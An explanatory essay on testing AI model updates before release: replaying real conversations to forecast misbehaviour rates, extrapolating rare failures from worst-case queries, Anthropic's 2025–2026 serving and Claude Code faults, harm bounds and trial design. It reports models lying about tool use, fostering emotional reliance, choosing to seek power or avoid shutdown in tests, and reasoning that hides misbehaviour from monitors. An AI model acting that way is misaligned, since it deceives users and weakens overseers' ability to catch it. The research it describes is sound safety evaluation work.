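The simulation successfully forecast that lying about tools would triple. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21.

The forecast for emotional reliance was below the old rate, but the true rate was two and a half times the old one. Williams and colleagues had about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 to replay. In a sample of that size, the forecast corresponds to about 21 answers and the true rate to about 64, a gap too large to be chance. OpenAI retired GPT-4o between the two sampling periods, so some of its most attached users may have moved to the newer models, but that is a guess. The forecast for delusional beliefs corresponds to only about six answers, so chance could explain that error.

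OpenAI's existing method for comparing models uses "challenging prompts", real requests on which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared this method with the replay on the cases where the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the challenging prompts in 7. When they included smaller changes, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

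A forecast that nothing will change is harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer to the actual rate than the old model's rate was for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse. Among the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was closer for 8. This comparison favours the replay, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor for all 11. A company also can't know before release which behaviours will change that much. Still, the replay sometimes predicted an increase, which a forecast of no change can never do.

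To find out why forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any large difference in the results had to come from the way the replay worked. Such differences accounted for most of the worst errors. With a perfectly realistic replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the replay differed from real use mainly because they ran the model on different software from the live service, which they have since corrected.

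Replaying more conversations doesn't remove this kind of error, just as more users couldn't correct the ratings in the GPT-4o trial. A behaviour that appears 25 times has a sampling error of only about 20%, which is less than the forecast's typical error. A company therefore couldn't confirm a 20% rise by comparing a replay with live data, however many conversations it used. It could do better by replaying the same conversations with both the old and new models, since some errors affect both. For example, the simulation put GPT-5.2's harassment rate at 37.6 per 100,000 when the real rate was 56.0, and it underestimated GPT-5.4's rate by a similar factor.

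### Agents and outside auditors

A coding agent is harder to replay because it may read files, run programs and send requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. At first, a model that compared real sessions with simulated ones mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the imitating model also had the original session, the code as it was at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only network access.

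Auditors outside OpenAI can't see its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. They were right about which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. This is a weak basis for approving a release, but outsiders can use WildChat to check whether a company's published rates are plausible.

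### Harms too rare for the sample

OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users sent ten messages each, a failure at exactly that rate would occur 45,000 times a week. A replay of 200,000 conversations would have a 37% chance of containing no example of it.

Discovering a new kind of misbehaviour takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reveal any kind that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% each. To have a 99.5% chance of seeing at least ten cases of one kind, they needed an expected count of 20 in 700,000 conversations, a rate of about 1 in 35,000.

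The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. Williams and colleagues say a similar audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. They treat this as limited evidence because calculator hacking is only one behaviour, is fairly common, and was already known to them.

For rarer failures, they suggest replaying more of the conversations where trouble is likely and correcting for the uneven sample. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, always within an identifiable 1% of them. The rate within that 1% is 1 in 100,000, so the company can rule it out with 300,000 clean replays instead of 30 million. It still needs about 30 million conversations to select from. It also has to be right about where the failure occurs, because these replays don't test the other 99%.

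### Forecasting from the worst ten queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small sample to forecast failures that don't appear in it. A model can give a different answer each time it gets the same query, so a query that produced a safe answer once may still have a small chance, called its elicitation probability, of producing a harmful one. Measuring this probability gives a number for every query, including those an ordinary test would record only as a pass.

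Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each query's elicitation probability, q, to a score, −log(−log q), and take the ten highest scores in the sample. They plot each of these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it to estimate the scores of rarer queries. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, predicts such a line for many kinds of distribution.

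On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log q by the same fraction. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, it will be about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000, a 0.2% chance, and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, a 1.7% chance. A user who sends that last query repeatedly would probably get a harmful answer within about 40 attempts.

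Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten, was too low 72% of the time.

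A few forecasts were very far off, since the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A line fitted to only ten queries can change noticeably with a different sample. But the method did much better when Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. The average error was then a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

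Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down, using multiple-choice questions and 100,000 sets of background instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it would do in a real task.

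The method needs many answers to each query, so 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries requires generating a million answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests abandoning unpromising queries early, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a sampling method whose probability estimates could be used in such forecasts.

Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude, always drawing the sample and the larger set from the same source. They didn't test what happens when people start asking different things. An attacker who learns which queries nearly work will write better ones, and the line fitted to the old queries doesn't account for this.

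### What happens after the answer

Both methods start from queries people have already written, but after a release, people may use a more capable model for new purposes. Changes in the mix of conversations caused only modest errors between the GPT-5 models, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same after a large jump in capability. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, and suggest using the most recent conversations.

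The replay tests only one answer from the new model in each conversation. The earlier replies come from the old model, so the replay can't show harm that the new model would have caused gradually over several replies. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts in early experiments. But their graders look for misbehaviour in a single answer, so they could miss dependence that grows through many answers that each look harmless.

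Some of the graders also need to read the model's written reasoning, because a lie is hard to distinguish from a mistake without knowing what the model was trying to do. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less monitorable, meaning that its reasoning revealed less about its behaviour. Part of the drop in flags could therefore be due to graders missing more misbehaviour. Tomek Korbak, who helped write the deployment simulation paper, said he was deeply worried by the trend, according to the news site Transformer.

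Users never see replayed answers, so a grader can count those that reinforce a delusion but can't tell whether the people who asked would have acted on them. The company can learn that only from real users, and the cases may be concentrated among people not yet known to be ill. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at a large medical centre in which 61% of the cases of "AI psychosis" involved patients in their first episode. A live trial with 616,000 users in each arm would include about 950 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the company would need more than their chats to learn what happened to them.

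## Anthropic's serving faults of 2025: harm concentrated on some users

A trial can also miss a common harm if the harm affects some users heavily and others not at all. In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave some people noticeably worse answers for weeks while others saw nothing wrong. The cause was faults in the servers and software that ran the existing models, not the release of a worse model.

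### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three separate bugs and gives the best figures for one in routing. From 5 August, the system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could read much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread requests across servers accidentally raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

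About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), had described the fault as affecting a small percentage of requests. Both can be true because an active user sends many requests. The risk also depended on where people bought access. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never exceeded 0.18%.

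Routing was "sticky", meaning once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. Suppose everyone sends 50 messages and 0.8% of all messages go to a faulty server. If the system routes each message independently, 33% of users get at least one bad answer, and most of them get only one. If it sends all of a user's messages to the same server, the failure rate per message is still 0.8%, but 0.8% of users get 50 bad answers and everyone else gets none.

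Stickiness also makes a fault easier to miss. An engineer who checks 10,000 messages from 200 users would expect to find about 80 bad answers with independent routing. With fully sticky routing, the engineer has a 20% chance of finding none.

The other two bugs began in late August. A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. An update to the way Claude picks each next word triggered an existing bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chip. As a result, Claude sometimes failed to consider the most likely word. This bug depended on details such as how many requests a server was handling together, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

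### Why the checks missed them

Anthropic normally evaluates changes with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks by engineers, and deploys them to small canary groups first. The benchmarks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy tests and didn't immediately connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's change.

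Anthropic doesn't say how large the canary groups were, but even quite large ones could miss the fault because unaffected requests dilute its effect on the average. Suppose an answer from the wrong server is 20 percentage points less likely to be good. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall share of good answers falls by 0.16 points, and by the usual power calculation a company needs about 1.3 million independent answers per arm to detect that. If 16% are affected, it needs about 3,300 per arm. A company that knows to compare the two kinds of server directly needs only about 90 answers from each.

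A canary also measures a fault only at its scale during the test. The routing bug stayed small for more than three weeks, then a different change increased it as much as twentyfold. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, which would help detect such growth.

Some of the damage could have been avoided without exposing any users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which run code on known inputs and check the result. The code that triggered the compiler bug gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a test could have used those results as a reference. But it would have caught the bug only if it used one of the affected configurations.

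Users of Claude Code had a similar experience in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes, each of which affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to make the tool faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
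- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep its answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The idle-session bug got past code reviews, automated tests and staff who used the product. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. According to Fortune (2026), some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic promised to have more staff use the exact public version, and to use longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make Claude less capable.

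The March change to the default was intentional. In Anthropic's tests, medium reasoning was slightly less capable but much faster for most tasks. The change could therefore help users with simple tasks and hurt those with hard ones. A gradual rollout that measured one average outcome would have combined these gains and losses.

### How many users an improvement can harm

Take the company with 10 million users again. Suppose a trial shows that 70% of users have a good week with the old version and 72% with the new one. Let h be the share of users who would have a good week with the old version but a bad one with the new. These are the people the update harms, and the other shares follow from h:

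| | Good week with new version | Bad week with new version | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good week with old version | 70% − h | h | 70% |
| Bad week with old version | 2% + h | 28% − h | 30% |
| Total | 72% | 28% | 100% |

No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 28%. If h is 0, the update helps 200,000 people and harms nobody. If h is 28%, it helps 3 million and harms 2.8 million.

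A larger trial measures the totals more precisely but doesn't narrow this range, because each user spends the week on only one version, so nobody observes the four cells inside the table. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that these limits are the tightest possible if the company knows nothing else about its users.

The company can narrow the range by grouping users according to what it knows about them. If a group's success rate is p₀ with the old version and p₁ with the new, the share of that group harmed is at least p₀ − p₁ (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. Kallus averages these limits over all groups.

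Suppose half the users write code and half only chat. The update lowers the coders' rate from 50% to 46% and raises the chatters' from 90% to 98%, so the overall rates are still 70% and 72%. Between 4% and 50% of coders are worse off, but at most 2% of chatters are. The range for the share of all users who are worse off therefore narrows from 0–28% to 2–26%. Since the lower limit is now above zero, the update must harm some users.

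Kallus found the same thing in data from a French experiment on job counselling for unemployed people. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would slightly raise the share who found work within six months. The overall rates were compatible with no harm to anyone, but once Kallus accounted for people's characteristics, the lower limit on the share harmed rose above zero. Some people would therefore have missed out on a job they would otherwise have found. The data can't identify those people individually, and the characteristics only slightly narrowed the range of possible values for the share harmed.

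AI companies have an advantage here because their users come back. A company could switch the same people between versions in different weeks, or run one request through both versions and compare the answers. Repeated comparisons would show which users consistently do worse, provided that one version's effects don't carry over into the weeks on the other, as the slow harms of a flattering model do.

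### When a loss counts for more than a gain

Up to this point h has made no difference to the decision, because one person's lost good week cancels another's gain. Many people would reject that, especially in medicine, where doctors promise first to do no harm. If a loss counts w times as much as a gain, the net benefit per user is

(0.02 + h) − wh = 0.02 − (w − 1)h.

When w is 2, the update is worth releasing only if h is below 2%. The trial can't show whether it is, because its results are consistent with any h up to 28%. If w is below about 1.07, the company should release the update, since it is a net gain even if h is 28%.

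With w at 2, the net benefit lies between −0.26 and +0.02. Under Manski's formula for partial approval, about 7% of users would get the update. The largest regret would then be 186,000 weighted good weeks, only slightly less than the 200,000 if the company kept the old version for everyone.

Knowing about the coders and chatters helps much more. It shows that the update harms at least 2% of users overall, so a full release can at best break even. Releasing the update to chatters alone is clearly right, because they gain eight points and it harms at most 2% of them.

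Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang study the general problem in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022). A trial can measure average outcomes, which are enough to determine the best policy when gains and losses have equal weight. With unequal weights, the best policy also depends on the chance that someone with given characteristics would be harmed, which a trial can't measure. The more weight losses get relative to gains, the more the best policy favours doing nothing over acting. Since the best policy is then unknowable, they look for a policy that minimizes the largest possible shortfall against an alternative.

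A good argument against giving losses extra weight is that the answer then depends on which version came first. Suppose the update helps 12% of users and harms 10%. With w at 2, the company shouldn't release it. But if the company had already released it, reverting to the old version would help 10% and harm 12%, so it shouldn't do that either. A user who would have done better on the new version may not see why their loss counts for less just because they never had it. The extra weight is easier to defend when people have built their work around the old version, as many of Claude Code's customers had.

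*Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (Tetenov, 2012) puts unequal weights on the planner's mistakes rather than on people's gains and losses. Regret from adopting a worse treatment counts K times as much as regret from rejecting a better one. The planner sets the adoption threshold so that the largest weighted regret is the same for both mistakes. When K is 1, the threshold is zero, which gives the empirical success rule. The new treatment has to lead by about 0.26 standard errors when K is 2, and by about 0.85 when K is 10.

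The calculation also shows how cautious conventional significance testing is. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a lead of 1.645 standard errors, which corresponds to a K of about 102. A company that requires significance before releasing an update is acting as if wrongly releasing it were about a hundred times as bad as wrongly holding it back.

More data helps with Tetenov's problem. In a trial of 84,000 users, a K of 2 means that the update must lead by 0.08 percentage points, and this margin shrinks towards zero as the trial grows. A larger trial does not reduce the uncertainty about h, so a company that says it is "being careful about harm" should say whether it fears picking the version that is worse on average or harming a minority with the version that is better on average.

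### Dividing the trial between groups

If the company can choose a version for each group separately, it needs enough trial users from every group. In *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues fix the total number of trial places and study how to divide them among groups. Each group has its own unknown treatment effect and a weight *a*, equal to its share of the population. If outcomes vary equally in all groups, the largest regret that a group with *n* places can contribute is proportional to *a*/√*n*.

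One more place reduces that contribution by an amount proportional to a/n^(3/2). The best division makes this amount equal for all groups, since otherwise moving a place from one group to another would reduce the total. Each group's places are then proportional to a^(2/3). This gives small groups more places than their share of the population, because an extra place helps more when a group has few.

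Other aims lead to other divisions. If the worst-off group's regret is what matters, groups with equally variable outcomes get equal numbers. If the company will make one decision for everyone, the places should match the population, because otherwise the trial's average describes the wrong mix of people. (That last result assumes that the researcher uses the raw average. Weighting each group's results by its share of the population would remove the bias.)

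Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a Covid-19 vaccine trial that would need 9,320 participants by their power calculation. People aged 65 and over make up 17% of the population, and their outcomes vary more than younger people's. The planner decides separately for each age group. The table shows regret per 10,000 people, measured in severe Covid cases with a small allowance for side effects.

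| Aim of the division | Places for under-65s | Places for 65 and over | Largest average regret | Largest regret in the worst-off group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest average regret | 6,100 | 3,218 | 4.60 | 9.36 |
| Match the population | 7,734 | 1,584 | 4.94 | 13.34 |
| Protect the worst-off group | 2,068 | 7,250 | 6.23 | 6.23 |

Matching the population costs little on average, about 7% more regret than the best division. Most of that cost falls on older people.

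A software canary is usually, at best, a representative sample of users. If a group, such as the speakers of one language, makes up 0.5% of the 10 million users, a 1% canary gives the new version to 100,000 people, including about 500 from that group. At a company with 100,000 users, a 1% canary would include about five people from the group.

Even with 500 group members on each version, the company could reliably detect a difference in the group's rate only if it were about eight points or more. An eight-point drop in the group's rate would lower the canary's overall average by 0.04 points, a fifth of that average's standard error. Rarer harms would be practically impossible to detect with groups this small, as the calculations for OpenAI's replayed conversations showed.

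The two-thirds rule would give the group about 2,850 of the 100,000 places. Splitting the places equally would put all 50,000 of its members in the trial, leaving nobody in the group to benefit from what the company learns. Hu and colleagues ignore this problem because their model doesn't count what happens to people inside the trial. They leave that extension for later work.

All these rules require the company to name the groups in advance. Nobody would have reserved places in the test for the users at risk in 2025, whose requests landed on particular servers, or for some of those at risk in 2026, who had left a session idle for an hour.

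### Who bears the cost

The two-thirds rule improves decisions for the small group by putting a larger share of its members at risk. In the example, 5.7% of them are in the trial, compared with about 1% of everyone else. The regret formula doesn't measure whether that is fair, because it adds up welfare across users, so later users' gains can offset the losses of people in the trial.

In a trial of 84,000 people, the 42,000 on the worse version lose a total of 420 good weeks if the versions differ by one point. Choosing by coin toss would lose 50,000 good weeks on average, so the trial is clearly worthwhile, although nobody asked those 42,000 people whether they would accept the loss.

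One defence is that users of a model also share in the gains. Someone on the worse version for a week loses 0.01 of a good week. If the model stays in use for another 25 weeks, choosing the right version with near certainty instead of at random gains the same person 0.125 of a good week. Before the company randomly selects the test users, everyone can therefore expect to gain more than they lose, including those it will select.

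This works only when harms are small and temporary and the company draws users fairly, rather than using the same people for every early stage. With 13 updates a year and a fresh 1% draw each time, an average user is in a canary about once in eight years, while a permanent member of the early group is in one every four weeks.

*Incorporating Ethics and Welfare into Randomized Experiments* (Narita, 2021) proposes a design that takes people's wishes into account. Participants receive equal budgets of artificial money and use them to buy chances of getting each treatment. A treatment costs less for people whom earlier evidence suggests it will help more, and prices adjust until demand matches the number of places. A computer then assigns treatments at random, with the chances people bought.

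Suppose there is one place on the new version, and Ann wants it while Ben prefers the old one. A coin toss would give both of them the version they don't want half the time. In Narita's design, Ann might get a 90% chance of the place and Ben 10%. Researchers can still estimate the effect without bias because they know everyone's chances and can compare people who had the same chances. Narita tested the idea on data from a water-cleaning experiment in Kenya and found that it would have made participants better off while giving similar estimates with similar precision.

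Strong preferences can make the results less precise. A comparison among people who all have a 90% chance of getting the new version needs about 2.8 times as many people as an even split. People also need to know what they are choosing, and few users could say in advance whether they want GPT-4o's next update. The design isn't a form of consent either, since Ben may still get the version he didn't want. An opt-in phase like OpenAI's alpha test gives him a real choice, but the company learns less about people who decline.

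Asking may also provoke objections that a silent release would avoid. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. Participants often thought it inappropriate to randomly assign people to one of two policies to compare them, even when other participants thought it fine to impose either policy on everyone without a test. Education and scientific knowledge made no difference. Some participants seemed to think that imposing a policy on half of a population requires consent but imposing it on everyone does not, and others seemed to think that experts should already know what works.

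Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) dispute this in *Critical Condition*, at least for companies. In their six studies, people found an experiment no less acceptable than its worst policy. The two papers conflict less than they seem to because they make different comparisons. An experiment can be less popular than the average of its policies and still be no less popular than the worst one. Either way, people's dislike of experiments is a poor reason to skip the trial and release an untested model to everyone, because that exposes more people without asking them.

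### Consent under the EU AI Act

European law requires consent for some of these tests. Article 60 of the EU's AI Act lets companies test certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. It covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the article to AI in some regulated products, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the Act in 2026.

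The company must submit a plan to the national authority for approval, and the test can normally last no more than six months, with one extension of up to six more. Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent beforehand. The company must tell them the test's purpose, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can leave at any time without giving a reason. Policing tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would make the test impossible, but they must then not harm the participants.

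Article 60 also requires that the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions can be effectively reversed and disregarded. This is stricter than requiring a software rollback, because it applies to what happened to the person. For example, an employer can reconsider an applicant whom a trial version rejected.

A general chatbot isn't a high-risk system just because many people rely on it, so these articles wouldn't have required OpenAI to ask anyone before testing its GPT-4o update, or Anthropic before changing how Claude Code reasons. They would matter if a company wanted to try a new model in a tool that ranks job applicants. But they cover tests done before a system goes on the market, and it is less clear what they require when a company only replaces the model in a tool already on sale.
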